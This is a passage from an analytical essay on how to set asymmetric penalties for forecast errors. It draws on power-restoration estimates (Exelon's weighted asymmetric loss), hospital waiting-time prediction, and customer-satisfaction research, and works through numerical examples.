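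Survey averages also depend on who replies. Suppose half of the customers with late power are annoyed and would give a 4 or 5 if asked, averaging 4.5, while the other half are furious and would give a 1. The true average is 2.75. If 10% of the annoyed customers and 30% of the furious ones return the form, the average falls to about 1.9, and lateness looks worse than it was. Selection can also make delay look better than it was, as when the least patient people in a waiting room go home before anybody hands them a form.

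### Choosing between records of errors

Asking for a comparison puts the trade-off directly to the person. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, goes part of the way. His method grew out of work at the US Census Bureau, where the errors lie in estimates such as the populations of towns and counties. He shows a decision-maker a series of pairs, each consisting of an actual value and the size of an error, and asks how acceptable each pair is, from 0% to 100%. The loss is 100 minus the answer. He then fits the formula

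loss = (size of error)^p × (actual value)^q

by taking logarithms, which turns it into an ordinary linear regression. The exponent p is positive, so larger errors are worse. The exponent q is negative, because an error of 500 people matters more in a town of 1,000 than in a city of a million.

Coleman assumes that the loss is symmetric and admits that this assumption is not harmless. His counterexample is William Tell, who would much rather shoot an inch above the apple than an inch below it. An analyst could drop the assumption by asking about the two directions separately. If a household finds a return three hours late 40% acceptable and one three hours early 88% acceptable, the losses are 60 and 12, and the asymmetry ratio at three hours is 5. This works only if the percentages measure harm on an even scale, so that a drop from 88% to 78% is as bad as a drop from 50% to 40%. The method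 also removes any pair rated 0%, meaning the errors that the person finds completely unacceptable, because the formula requires the loss to keep growing with the error.

A symmetric formula of this kind can still produce lopsided forecasts because, as with the absolute percentage error, an hour of error weighs most in short outages. With p = 1 and q = −1/2, the best forecast in the running example is about 1.4 hours, and 80% of outages last longer than that. Coleman designed the formula to compare finished sets of estimates. A utility that instead trained its forecasts on it would announce times that are usually too short, even though its customers had rated late and early errors as equally bad.

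For groups of people who disagree, Coleman suggests trying several loss functions and checking whether they rank the predictions in the same order. The dispatcher and the website from the earlier example show how useful that can be. Averaged over all outages, the dispatcher's forecasts are 1 hour too short and 5.75 hours too long, counting zero whenever the miss is in the other direction. The website's are 2.79 hours too short and 2.79 hours too long. The dispatcher has the lower pinball loss whenever the ratio exceeds

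(5.75 − 2.79) / (2.79 − 1) ≈ 1.65.

A utility choosing between the two only has to be confident that the ratio is above 1.65, so it doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 3 or 8.

An analyst can use the same arithmetic to infer the ratio from a household's choices. A household that sees both records and prefers the dispatcher's has a ratio above 1.65. The analyst then offers it the record of a more cautious forecaster, whose forecasts average half an hour too short and 8.25 hours too long. This record is better than the dispatcher's only if the ratio is above 5. If the household stays with the dispatcher, its ratio lies between 1.65 and 5, and the best announcement in the running example lies between 5.8 and 10.8 hours. Three more questions, each halving the remaining range of quantiles, would narrow the range of announcements to less than an hour.

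Hiranandani and co-authors developed this kind of search and called it *metric elicitation*. They ask a person to compare classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that make each kind of mistake at different rates. Comparing options is easier than giving a number, since few people could say outright that an hour late is 3.4 times as bad as an hour early.

The search assumes that the person has a stable ratio and can recognise it in a table of averages. Ten outages that each run an hour late have the same average lateness as nine punctual ones and one that runs ten hours late. Someone who depends on an oxygen concentrator will not see these as equal, but they look identical in a question that shows only averages. Also, if the household misreads the first question, every later question covers the wrong half of the range.

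### Inferring weights from past forecasts

Economists often have access to forecasts but not to the forecasters who made them. If a forecaster minimises pinball loss and knows the distribution of outcomes, economists can calculate the ratio from the share of outcomes above the forecast. If one outage in six lasts longer than announced, the ratio is 5. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann published a general method in 2005 that covers both pinball loss and asymmetric squared error, and applied it to the International Monetary Fund's and the OECD's forecasts of budget deficits.

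*Estimating Loss Functions of Experts* (Franses, Legerstee and Paap, 2011) applies a simpler version to forecasts from a large pharmaceutical company. Each month a statistical program forecast the sales of each product, and a manager in each of 35 countries then issued their own forecast. The data covered 1,038 products and 24,897 forecasts. Assuming pinball loss, the managers' forecasts implied an average asymmetry ratio of 1.40, with under-prediction weighted more heavily. The ratio was significantly above 1 for 26 of the 35 managers. The program's forecasts gave an average ratio of 1.03. The managers' higher ratio fits a preference for having too much medicine in stock over running out.

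It also fits a manager who is simply too optimistic. Franses and colleagues allow for this by splitting the average error into two parts:

average error = b + s × z.

Here b is a fixed bias, s is the standard deviation of the product's possible sales, and z depends on the ratio. At a ratio of 1.4, the manager forecasts the 58% quantile, which for a normal distribution lies 0.21 standard deviations above the mean. The method can separate the bias from the padding because b is the same for all of a manager's products, while the padding grows with s.

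But adjustments made out of habit can also grow with s. Suppose one product sells 100 boxes a month with a standard deviation of 10, and another sells 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. A manager who habitually adds 2.1% to every forecast adds 2.1 boxes to the first and 21 to the second. A ratio of 1.4 would produce the same forecasts, so the regression would indicate a preference that the manager doesn't have.

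The method also requires a guess about how uncertain the managers felt. Franses and colleagues took this uncertainty from a simple model that predicts each month's sales from the previous month's. If a manager knew enough to halve that uncertainty, the same forecasts would imply a ratio of about 2 instead of 1.4. Changing the assumed shape of the loss from pinball to LINEX also reduced the number of managers with a significant asymmetry from 26 to 18.

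The running example shows how completely different motives can leave the same record. Three dispatchers each announce 8 hours and 19 minutes for every outage:

- The first thinks an hour late is three times as bad for customers as an hour early, and announces the 75% quantile.
- The second treats both directions as equal but wrongly believes that outages last 12 hours on average, and announces the median of that belief.
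- The third has no view about customers, but gets a bonus if three quarters of outages end by the announced time.

In all three cases, one outage in four runs late, so the analyst infers a ratio of 3. Only the first dispatcher's ratio is related to what customers want.

A partial check is to compare different kinds of outage. A well-informed dispatcher with a ratio of 3 should be late on a quarter of the quick repairs and a quarter of the slow ones. One who is late on 10% of the quick repairs and 40% of the slow ones is misjudging the repairs. But a dispatcher who announces the median and believes every repair takes twice as long as it really does would also be late on a quarter of each, because doubling the median of an exponential distribution gives its 75% quantile. To tell error from preference, the utility would have to ask dispatchers for their honest median as well as their announcement.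 Even then, a bonus would look like a preference, since it also makes the announcement longer than the median.

### Who answers for the users

Even a perfect estimate describes only the preferences of the person who supplied the data, and in most of these examples someone else was affected by the errors. Clinicians rated risks to patients, and sales managers set forecasts for a company. Coleman looks for an impartial decision-maker with no interest in any particular area. That makes sense for judging population estimates, since every town might like a larger count, but for a power outage it would exclude the people whose tolerance the loss is supposed to reflect.

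According to Benesch, the survey for the Surveillance Error Grid included 28 non-clinicians alongside the 206 clinicians, and their answers showed no difference. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because if each non-clinician rated two of the four patients, each patient had about 14 such ratings, enough to reveal only a large disagreement. Benesch also says that all 234 people's answers went into the grid. But Kovatchev and colleagues averaged 412 responses, exactly two for each clinician, so the non-clinicians' answers probably did not affect the grid's surface.

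Experts have an advantage when users can't feel the harm. A child with hyperinsulinism may have dangerously low glucose without any symptoms, and a family that never learned of the episode would report being satisfied with the sensor. But experts rating clinical risk leave out problems such as pain and annoyance. One of the ten patients in Worth and colleagues' study stopped using the sensor after eight weeks because inserting it hurt and its alarms were irritating. Worth and colleagues call for researchers to record families' experiences.

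A utility that asks its dispatchers to set the ratio would face a similar gap. Dispatchers know how repairs go wrong, and they hear from customers who are still without power after the announced time. They are less likely to hear from a family that paid for a hotel room and then didn't need it.

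## Turning a reported tolerance into a formula

A utility can make its restoration estimates more optimistic by assuming a faster repair rate, or more conservative by assuming a slower one. Wanik, Anagnostou and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated Time of Restoration (ETR) Guidance for Electric Distribution Networks*, studied three storms in Connecticut that each took between 9 and 11 days to clear up. They estimated the restoration time by dividing the number of outages by the number that the available crews could repair in a day. They left the choice of rate to the utility, noting that estimates in either direction lead people to prepare too much or too little, and that both have advantages and disadvantages.

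Exelon's engineers used a customer survey to make this choice. Besides the sharp drop in satisfaction after late returns, Bogireddy and colleagues report a limit to customers' tolerance of early ones: beyond 8 hours, satisfaction fell again. They turned this pattern into a loss with three rates:

- Under-prediction costs 5 units per hour.
- Over-prediction of up to 8 hours costs 1 unit per hour.
- Over-prediction of more than 8 hours costs 2 units per hour, counted from the first hour.

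If the utility announces 10 hours and the power returns after 1 hour, which is 9 hours early, the penalty is therefore 18.

### How the Exelon model performed

The model is a *transformer*, a type of neural network that processes sequences. Here the sequence is the utility's record of an outage, including how many customers have lost power and whether a crew is on its way, and the model revises its estimate with every update. The first version of the paper, which Bogireddy and colleagues published in May 2025, used data from 34,000 storm outages at three operating companies. A later version uses 242,928 outages at six.

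Their *weighted asymmetric error* is the average penalty under the three rates. In the later version, the model's weighted asymmetric error was a median of 36.9% lower than that of the utilities' published estimates, and a median of 11.3% lower than that of the best of the other machine-learning models.

Some of the 36.9% could come from padding. In the running example, a utility that announces the median of 4.16 hours has an average penalty of 16.2. If it announced 8 hours for every outage instead, the penalty would fall 29% to 11.5, even though the utility would know nothing more about any outage. Exelon's dispatchers could not have been aiming for a low weighted asymmetric error when they made the published estimates, because the score didn't exist yet. The 11.3% is better evidence of forecasting skill, provided the researchers trained the competing model on the same loss.

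The first version leaves some doubt about that. The competing neural networks had training settings similar to the new model's, but the paper doesn't specify the loss for the models built from decision trees. Those models predicted too short a time in 27% to 49% of cases, as one might expect from a symmetric loss. If they were trained with one, they were at a disadvantage because they were scored on a different loss from the one they minimized, like the dispatcher who announced the 5/6 quantile and lost to a website on squared error.

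The first version also breaks the results down by company and storm size. The new model had the lowest weighted asymmetric error in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both for small storms, another transformer's error was about 40% lower. (The version's headline figure, a 19% improvement, comes from a different score called Customer Satisfaction Impact, which counts misses without measuring their size.)

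With a ratio of 5, pinball loss should lead the model to under-predict the length of about one outage in six, and the 8-hour threshold should raise that share somewhat. On the test storms, however, the new model's share of under-predictions ranged from 2% to 37%. Some of this variation is probably luck. The researchers included at least two storms of each size in each company's test data, but outages in the same storm share the same weather and repair crews. A test on thousands of outages may therefore be closer to a test on a handful of storms, and a model that under-predicts at the right rate on average can still do so far too often in the next storm.

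### Where the 5 and the 2 came from

Knowing that customers dislike late returns more than early ones isn't enough to set a ratio. In the May 2025 version, Bogireddy and colleagues take the 8-hour limit from Exelon's own survey but credit the 5 and the 2 to J.D. Power, a market research company. They say these two numbers are based on "the relative proportions of customer dissatisfaction" with under-predictions and with over-predictions of more than 8 hours.

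They cite a J.D. Power press release, *Higher Monthly Bills Contribute to Decline in Customer Satisfaction with Electric Utilities* (2023). It reports that satisfaction fell by 18 points to 713 out of 1,000, that the average monthly bill reached $178 and that 58% of customers had been unaware of rate increases. It also names the top utility in each region. It doesn't mention restoration times or include any figures that would yield a 5 or a 2. The paper lists the author as "Geno, E.", apparently a garbled version of Geno Effler, the release's press contact.

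The numbers might come from the full study behind the release, which drew on 104,801 online interviews. J.D. Power sells the results by subscription. The current edition of its *Electric Utility Residential Customer Satisfaction Study* has more than 140 questions, covers reliability and the information that utilities provide, and profiles Exelon's companies, among others. Exelon's engineers may well have seen relevant figures there, but most readers of the paper cannot check.

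The later version keeps the 5 and the 2, but Bogireddy and colleagues now credit them to an internal customer survey. Neither version reports how many customers answered, what they were asked or how uncertain the estimates are, so a reader can't tell whether the answers clearly supported 5 or would have fitted 3 or 8 equally well. The researchers test how sensitive their results are to the constants, but this cannot show which values customers would choose.

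Another problem with the earlier explanation is that it treats a proportion of dissatisfied customers as a penalty per hour. Suppose 50% of customers were dissatisfied when their power came back late, and 20% were dissatisfied when it came back more than 8 hours early. The ratio between the two *events* would be 2.5 to 1, regardless of the number of hours involved. Now suppose the loss uses 5 and 2 as hourly penalties, and the utility in the running example announces 10.75 hours. Customers whose power is late wait another 6 hours on average, for an average penalty of 30. Those whose power returns more than 8 hours early get it back 9.5 hours early on average, for an average penalty of 19. The ratio between the two events is now about 1.6 to 1, not the 2.5 to 1 implied by the customers' answers.

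The remaining rate, 1 unit per hour for smaller over-predictions, also fits the survey poorly. Customers reportedly tolerate a return up to 8 hours early, which would imply no penalty in that range, yet the formula penalizes a return 8 hours early as much as one 96 minutes late.

There is a good reason to penalize over-predictions slightly even when customers tolerate them. Suppose a repair is certain to last between 3 and 5 hours. If over-predictions of up to 8 hours carried no penalty, every announcement from 5 to 11 hours would have zero loss, and nothing in the loss would favor 5 over 11. A small penalty keeps the forecast close to what the utility knows. But the engineer has to choose its size, and the asymmetry ratio depends on that choice. With a penalty of half a unit per hour, the ratio would be 10 instead of 5.

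### One survey finding, several formulas

Even if 5, 1 and 2 are the right hourly rates, the engineer still has to decide which hours the 2 applies to. In the Exelon formula it applies to the whole error once the error passes 8 hours, so the penalty jumps from 8 to 16. The engineer could instead apply the higher rate only to the hours beyond the eighth, as a tax system does with income above a threshold. The penalty would then rise more steeply after 8 hours but would not jump.

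The table compares these formulas with plain pinball loss, which has no threshold, and with a loss that is zero for the first 8 hours of over-prediction and rises by 2 for each hour after that. The bottom rows show the best forecast in the running example and how often the power would return later than announced.

| | Exelon formula | Higher rate on the excess only | No threshold | First 8 hours free |
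|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, 3 hours late | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Penalty, 3 hours early | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalty, 8 hours early | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Penalty, 9 hours early | 18 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Best forecast | 8.0 hours | 9.5 hours | 10.8 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Share that return late | 26% | 20% | 17% | 16% |

If the power fails at noon, the Exelon formula leads to an announced return time of 8 pm, and the version that does not penalize small over-predictions leads to one just after 11 pm. Both formulas fit the statement that customers resent late returns, tolerate returns up to 8 hours early, and become less satisfied beyond that.

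**No threshold.** This is pinball loss with a ratio of 5, so the best forecast is the 5/6 quantile, 10.75 hours.

**Higher rate on the excess only.** The balance that led to the 5/6 quantile gains one term, because moving the forecast later now costs 1 extra unit for every outage that ends more than 8 hours before x. With F(x) again as the share of outages that end by x, the move stops paying when

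F(x) + F(x − 8) = 5 × (1 − F(x)).

For the exponential distribution, this becomes

e^(x/6) = (6 + e^(8/6)) / 2 ≈ 4.90,

which gives x ≈ 9.5 hours.

No outage can end before it starts, so a forecast of 8 hours or less can't be more than 8 hours too long. For these forecasts, the Exelon formula is the same as pinball loss. Since the best pinball forecast is 10.75 hours, the average penalty is still falling when the forecast reaches 8 hours.

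Moving the forecast from 8 hours to 8 hours and 1 minute would lower the average penalty by about 0.010 under pinball loss. But roughly one outage in 360 ends within its first minute, and the penalty for each of these would jump by 8 units. That would add about 0.022 to the average, more than twice the reduction. Each further minute would also add more to the average than it removes, so the best forecast is exactly 8.0 hours.

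With the other two rates unchanged, the announcement in this example is 8 hours at every asymmetry ratio from 2.8 to 7.8, so a survey to establish whether the ratio is 3 or 7 would not change it. The jump has far more influence here than the ratio, which supposedly came from customers.

The forecast lands on exactly 8.0 partly because exponential outages are most likely to end in their first few minutes. If quick endings were rare, the jump would usually pull the forecast down without pinning it to the threshold. Its effect also depends on how long outages last, as the best forecasts for three exponential distributions show:

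| Average outage | Exelon formula | Higher rate on the excess only | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 6 hours | 8.0 hours | 9.5 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 24 hours | 29.8 hours | 31.4 hours | 43.0 hours |

The threshold never matters for the shortest outages. For the longest ones, the jump makes little difference, but the higher rate shortens the forecast by more than 11 hours. When an outage could end at any time over the next two days, most over-predictions exceed 8 hours. Nearly every additional hour of over-prediction then adds 2 units to the loss, so the asymmetry ratio is effectively 5/2 = 2.5. A household in a severe storm would get a much less cautious forecast than the "five times as bad" rule implies. Customers might want that, since a very long estimate may send them to a hotel unnecessarily, but an 8-hour limit from a survey of storm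 outages in general doesn't establish that they would.

Exelon has launched POSEIDON, an AI platform that sends customers power restoration updates during major storms. If it uses a loss like this one, the choice of formula could shift the restoration times customers receive by several hours.

### What the smoothing and the lemma cover

The jump also causes trouble in training. An optimiser adjusts a model by following the slope of the loss, which is how much the penalty changes when the forecast moves slightly. As the forecast moves later, the slope of the Exelon formula is −5 while the forecast is too short, +1 while it is up to 8 hours too long, and +2 after that. The formula that applies the higher rate only to the excess has the same slopes. The two formulas differ only in the jump, which happens at a single point and so doesn't affect the slope on either side.

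Ordinary training on the Exelon formula exactly as written would therefore lead to a forecast of 9.5 hours in the running example, even though the same formula, used as an evaluation score, is lowest at 8.0 hours. The May 2025 version describes no smoothing, so its models may have had this problem.

In the later version, Bogireddy and colleagues smooth the loss on a scale of 0.25 hours, which turns the jump into a steep ramp that an optimiser can follow. The best forecast in the running example stays within a few minutes of 8.0 hours, so training and scoring agree again. But the loss for a return 8.5 hours early is still about twice the loss for one 7.5 hours early, and neither version offers evidence that customers experience such an abrupt change. Eight hours could be the point where their patience runs out, or it could be the edge of an answer category in the questionnaire.

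The later version also proves a lemma, a short mathematical result, about the loss, but it applies only to errors within 8 hours. In that range the formula is ordinary pinball loss, and the best forecast is the 5/6 quantile. In the running example that quantile is 10.75 hours. If the utility announces it, every outage that ends in the first 2 hours and 45 minutes, 37% of the total, produces an error of more than 8 hours. The lemma would lead an engineer to expect one outage in six to run late, but the forecast that minimises the full formula leaves more than one in four running late.

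The lemma holds when the utility knows enough about how long a repair will take. For the repair that will take between 3 and 5 hours, no sensible forecast is 8 hours too long, and every formula that penalizes small over-predictions gives 4 hours and 40 minutes. The choice of formula matters most early in a storm, when the utility has the least information.

### A dissatisfaction score without satisfaction data

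Hospitals face a similar choice when they tell patients how long they will wait. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dissatisfaction-considered waiting time prediction for outpatients with interpretable machine learning*, studied two departments of a large South Korean hospital. Their main example is the endocrinology department, where about 200 patients a day wait an average of 37 minutes. The researchers define the error as the actual wait minus the forecast, so a positive error is an under-prediction.

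They trained models with LINEX and with an asymmetric squared error that they call Quad-Quad. Its weights are α for under-prediction and 1 − α for over-prediction, so an α of 0.8 gives an asymmetry ratio of 4, and 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. At α = 1, over-prediction adds nothing to the loss. The forecasts were then too short for only 0.6% of patients, but their root-mean-squared error was 66 minutes, almost twice the average wait.

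However, the ratio of 4 applies to errors in the square root of the wait, not to errors in minutes. Shin and colleagues trained the models to predict the square root because a few waits were very long. If a patient waits 36 minutes, the square root is 6. A forecast of 16 minutes is 20 minutes too short, and its square root is 4, so the error is 2. A forecast of 56 minutes is 20 minutes too long, but its square root is about 7.5, so the error is only 1.5. After squaring these errors and applying the 4-to-1 weights, the loss for the short forecast is 7.3 times the loss for the long one. A ratio of 4 in minutes would require a smaller α.

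Padding worried the hospital too. A patient who believes a forecast that is far too long may leave the waiting room and miss the doctor's call. To choose among the trained models, Shin and colleagues therefore built the *dissatisfaction-aware asymmetric error score*, or DAES:

DAES = (share of under-predictions × their root-mean-squared error) + (share of over-predictions beyond a threshold × their root-mean-squared error).

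A lower score is better. Over-predictions within the threshold add nothing to the score, so it treats small over-predictions as fully tolerable, unlike the Exelon formula. Beyond the threshold, it gives no extra weight to errors in either direction, although missing a turn could easily be worse for a patient than waiting another half hour.

After interviewing nurses about their concerns, the researchers set the threshold at 30 minutes. They then compared models using cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Quad-Quad with α = 0.8 had the lowest score, 6.729, compared with 6.730 for a LINEX model and 9.204 for ordinary squared error.

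On separate test data, the selected model under-predicted the wait for 27% of patients, compared with 46% for a model trained and tuned on squared error. The share of patients called more than 30 minutes early rose from 1.0% to 4.5%, and the root-mean-squared error rose from 15.0 to 16.5 minutes. If patients mind late calls as much as the researchers assume, that looks like a reasonable trade.

How far the trade should go depends on the threshold. Shin and colleagues repeated the selection with different values, and the models they ended up with behaved very differently:

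| Threshold in the score | Selected loss | Called later than forecast | Called more than 30 minutes early | Root-mean-squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | LINEX, coefficient 0.1 | 44% | 1.4% | 14.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | LINEX, coefficient 0.4 | 37% | 2.1% | 15.2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Quad-Quad, ratio 4 | 27% | 4.5% | 16.5 minutes |
| 40 minutes | Quad-Quad, ratio 9 | 17% | 8.8% | 19.5 minutes |

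If the nurses' concerns had suggested a threshold of 40 minutes instead of 20, less than half as many patients would have been called later than forecast, but about four times as many would have been called more than half an hour early. The researchers say a hospital can adjust the threshold, which is useful if the hospital can find out which setting its patients prefer.

The same threshold can also produce different ratios in different departments. With a threshold of 30 minutes, the score selected a ratio of 4 in endocrinology but 9 in neurosurgery, where the average wait is 29 minutes. Forecasts in neurosurgery rarely overshoot by more than half an hour, so the score hardly penalizes heavy padding. Shin and colleagues noticed that raising the threshold beyond 25 minutes made no further difference there, and they recommend staying within that limit. They based this advice on the spread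 of the model's errors and had no evidence that neurosurgery patients were less tolerant of late calls.

Multiplying a share by a root-mean-squared error has a stranger effect, because a patient's short delay counts for much more on a day when other patients had terrible forecasts. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients are each called 40 minutes late and the rest exactly on time. The share is 0.1 and the root-mean-squared error among late patients is 40, so the score is 4.0. If another 10 patients are called one minute late, the share doubles but the error falls only to 28.3, and the score rises to 5.7. On their own, those ten one-minute delays would have scored 0.1. This difference is hard to reconcile with any account of how a patient called one minute late feels.

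Shin and colleagues used the hospital's computer logs from June to September 2020, which record when patients registered, joined the queue and went in to see the doctor. They did not measure patients' satisfaction. The belief that late calls cause more dissatisfaction comes from earlier research and hospital staff. The researchers preferred logs to questionnaires, which they describe as expensive, slow and limited to isolated moments. Logs are enough to train a model to predict waits, but these patients never saw the new forecasts, so even a questionnaire from those months could not have shown whether a padded forecast would have left them more satisfied.

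## Satisfaction, usefulness and differences between users

If the Korean hospital had shown patients its padded forecasts and their satisfaction had gone up, it would still not know whether the forecasts were useful to them. *Reported satisfaction* is a rating given after the event. It can differ from a person's *preference* between two forecasters, which the questions about the dispatcher and the website were meant to find, and from the *decision value* of a forecast, meaning how much it improves people's decisions. According to Green Mountain Power's *How do you estimate my power restoration time*, the utility publishes estimates so that customers can "plan and safely await restoration", which concerns decision value, whereas Exelon's survey measured satisfaction.

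### A satisfied household that is worse off

When the power fails at noon, a family has to decide whether to spend the night with relatives. Going costs $100, mostly because nobody will be at home to keep the refrigerated food on ice, so the family throws it out before leaving. Staying costs almost nothing if the power is back by 10 pm. If it isn't, the family has to find a hotel in the middle of the night, at a cost of $300. (The amounts are invented.)

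Going makes sense if the chance of an outage lasting past 10 pm is above 100/300, or one third. In the running example, the chance is e^(−10/6) ≈ 19%, so staying costs $57 on average and the family should stay.

But the family doesn't know the distribution. It knows only the announced time, and it leaves if that time is later than 10 pm. It stays if the utility announces the median, 4:10 pm, but throws out the food and leaves if the utility announces the 5/6 quantile, 10:45 pm. Suppose the utility announces 10:45 pm and the power returns at 3 pm. The food would have been safe, so the family has lost $100 unnecessarily. It may still be delighted, because the power is back almost eight hours earlier than announced. If the utility had announced 4:10 pm, the family would have kept its food but been less surprised by the early return, and perhaps given a lower rating.

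The Exelon formula happens to rank the two announcements correctly here, with a penalty of 7.75 for the padded one and 1.2 for the median. The version that takes customers' reported tolerance most literally doesn't penalize the first 8 hours, so it gives both announcements a penalty of zero.

Too little padding can also mislead the family. In a worse storm, with a mean outage of 10 hours, the chance of a night without power rises to 37%, and the family should go. Announcing the median, 6:56 pm, would keep it at home. The 2/3 quantile, which is 6:35 pm in the first storm and 10:59 pm in the second, leads to the right decision in both. In general, if the loss from leaving is C and the loss from being caught is K, the family needs the 1 − C/K quantile, whatever its deadline. The corresponding asymmetry ratio is K/C − 1, which is 2 for this family. For somebody on an oxygen concentrator, being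 caught might be 21 times as bad as leaving, so the ratio would be 20.

### Expectations, tolerance and loss aversion

The family's delight fits a long-standing theory of satisfaction. Oliver proposed in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) that people judge a service against what they expected of it. Satisfaction starts from the expectation and moves up or down with the gap between outcome and expectation, which researchers call *disconfirmation*. If the announced time sets the expectation, this gap is the forecast error, so it is natural to plot satisfaction against forecast error.

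People can hold more than one expectation, though. Spechbach, Rochat and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' time perception in the waiting room of an ambulatory emergency unit*, surveyed 509 patients in Geneva. On average, patients expected to wait 95 minutes, thought 65 minutes was the longest reasonable wait, and actually waited 78. The average wait was therefore 17 minutes shorter than expected but 13 minutes longer than reasonable. An analyst who used the first standard would call these patients early, and one who used the second would call them late. (The patients answered after most of their wait was over, which may have influenced what they remembered expecting.)

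Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman combined two standards into a *zone of tolerance*, which runs from the service customers hope for down to the least they will accept. Exelon's 8-hour limit is similar, but it starts from the announced time, which may itself be unacceptable. A family that can manage six hours without power may not be satisfied if the utility announces twelve, even if the power returns exactly on time. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* makes the same point about the theory in general, that confirming a bad expectation is unlikely to satisfy anyone.

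*Loss aversion*, Kahneman and Tversky's idea that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size, predicts the direction of the asymmetry. Losses and gains are measured from a reference point. If that point is the announced time, an hour late is a loss and an hour early is a gain, so satisfaction should fall faster with lateness than it rises with earliness.

The asymmetry ratio in pinball loss compares two penalties, but satisfaction data can compare a loss with a gain. Suppose being an hour late lowers a customer's rating by two points and being an hour early raises it by one. The one-point increase is a reward, so treating it as a penalty to get a ratio of 2 reverses its sign.

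### Which hurts more, late or early?

Customer surveys mostly support the steeper slope on the late side. Anderson (1994), in *Cross-Category Variation in Customer Satisfaction and Retention*, analysed Swedish customers' ratings of 57 competing firms on ten-point scales. On average, an extra point of "worse than expected" lowered satisfaction by 0.22, while an extra point of "better than expected" raised it by 0.08. The ratings covered quality in general, from cars to banks, and Anderson left out state-owned monopolies. Most households can't switch to another power grid, so it's unclear how well the result applies to them.

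In *The clock is ticking—Or is it?*, Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson (2023) found that a shorter wait than expected raised satisfaction more than a longer one lowered it, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. Participants asked a restaurant chain's online chat for a price and waited 92 seconds, about four minutes or 382 seconds. A separate group had said they would expect to wait about four minutes. The short wait raised satisfaction with the waiting time by 23 points out of 100, and the long wait lowered it by 10. Caruelle and colleagues suggest that people play down the value of time they have lost ("what could I have done with two minutes anyway?") but have no reason to play down time they have gained.

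In a second experiment, 301 people imagined queuing at a supermarket checkout. Some had only their own expectation to go on, while others read that the store displayed an estimated wait. Their average ratings were:

| Source of the expectation | 5 minutes early | On time | 5 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own experience | 80 | 57 | 45 |
| The store's estimate | 82 | 71 | 42 |

With the store's estimate, being late lowered satisfaction by 28 points and being early raised it by only 12, so the asymmetry reversed. Most of the change came from the middle column, because displaying an estimate made people happier when it was accurate and made little difference when it was wrong. People who waited longer than the store's estimate were also more likely to feel that the store had broken a promise.

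This is the better comparison for a utility, which also announces a time. It supports weighting late returns more heavily but not penalizing early ones, because satisfaction was highest when the wait was shorter than announced. As in surveys after real outages, the ratings mix the effect of a wrong estimate with the pleasure of a shorter wait.

Exelon's survey found that satisfaction dropped when power returned more than 8 hours earlier than estimated, plausibly because people act on a long outage estimate, for example by leaving home, and then regret it. Five minutes at a checkout could hardly produce the same effect. If this explanation is right, the drop comes from decisions people made needlessly, and this part of the curve comes closest to measuring an estimate's value for making decisions.

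Caruelle and colleagues also looked for the point at which customers lose patience. In a third experiment, with 439 people and real waits of 30 seconds to seven and a half minutes, satisfaction began to fall at an increasing rate only when the wait was more than about 3.4 times as long as expected. Their tolerance was mostly for lateness, whereas Exelon's customers reportedly tolerate earliness. The participants relied on their own expectations, so the experiment doesn't show where the limit would be after an official announcement.

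### The case for using ratings anyway

A defender of satisfaction-based losses doesn't need loss aversion to be a law of nature. The argument can rest on four premises:

1. Every loss function assumes something about the costs of errors.
2. The people who use the forecast bear those costs.
3. Their satisfaction ratings reveal how large the costs are.
4. One curve fitted to the ratings can stand for all users.

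If all four are true, a designer who uses absolute error is ignoring evidence about what customers want and assuming equal costs instead.

A utility can hardly avoid assuming some relative penalty for estimates that are too early or too late. It could estimate the whole distribution of possible times and let its customers choose the penalties, but any single time it publishes still implies a ratio between them. Even the usual score for an entire distribution involves a choice of weights, because it averages pinball loss over all quantile levels.

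The premise that users bear the harm from errors is mostly right, but other people can be affected too. For example, a padded outage estimate can fill a shelter with families who could have stayed at home, and the utility has to answer angry calls. A designer can account for harm to others separately, and it is no reason to ignore harm to the household. When users can't feel the harm, as with low glucose, someone else has to judge it for them.

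The central question is whether ratings reflect harm. The family that threw out its food is one counterexample, and there is evidence of a wider gap. JD Power's *Disasters Become a Fact of Life for Many U.S. Electric Utility Customers* (2025) reports that customers' longest outages averaged 18.2 hours in the South, more than in any other US region. Southern customers also gave their utilities the highest satisfaction score, 530 out of 1,000 compared with 504 nationally. JD Power attributes this to good marks for safety, reliability, trust and digital service, among other things. The comparison is loose because the regional scores include customers who had no outage, but a utility could not infer from the South's high score that households there had suffered least.

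*Effects of actual waiting time, perceived waiting time, information delivery* (Thompson, Yarnold and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar result for hospitals, based on telephone interviews with 1,631 emergency patients a few weeks after their visits. Patients who thought they had waited less than expected were more satisfied, but actual waiting time did not predict satisfaction. The paper suggests that managing expectations might improve satisfaction more effectively than shortening waits, so a hospital might raise satisfaction without getting anyone to a doctor sooner.

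Other studies find that the actual wait matters. In Geneva, Spechbach and colleagues found that patients who waited longer also perceived a longer wait, even after accounting for how they thought the staff had treated them. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* describes a laboratory experiment in which performance influenced satisfaction both directly and through expectations. Ratings are therefore more responsive to real hardship, but no better at isolating the loss from a forecast error.

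Expectations can also influence a rating even when the forecast is correct. Schiebler's dissertation, *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, concludes from a meta-analysis that consumers pull their satisfaction ratings towards what they expected. Suppose two neighbours hear the same announcement and get their power back exactly on time. One has always thought well of the utility and gives it an 8, while the other expects poor service and gives it a 6. The two-point difference doesn't measure how bad a forecast error would be for either of them.

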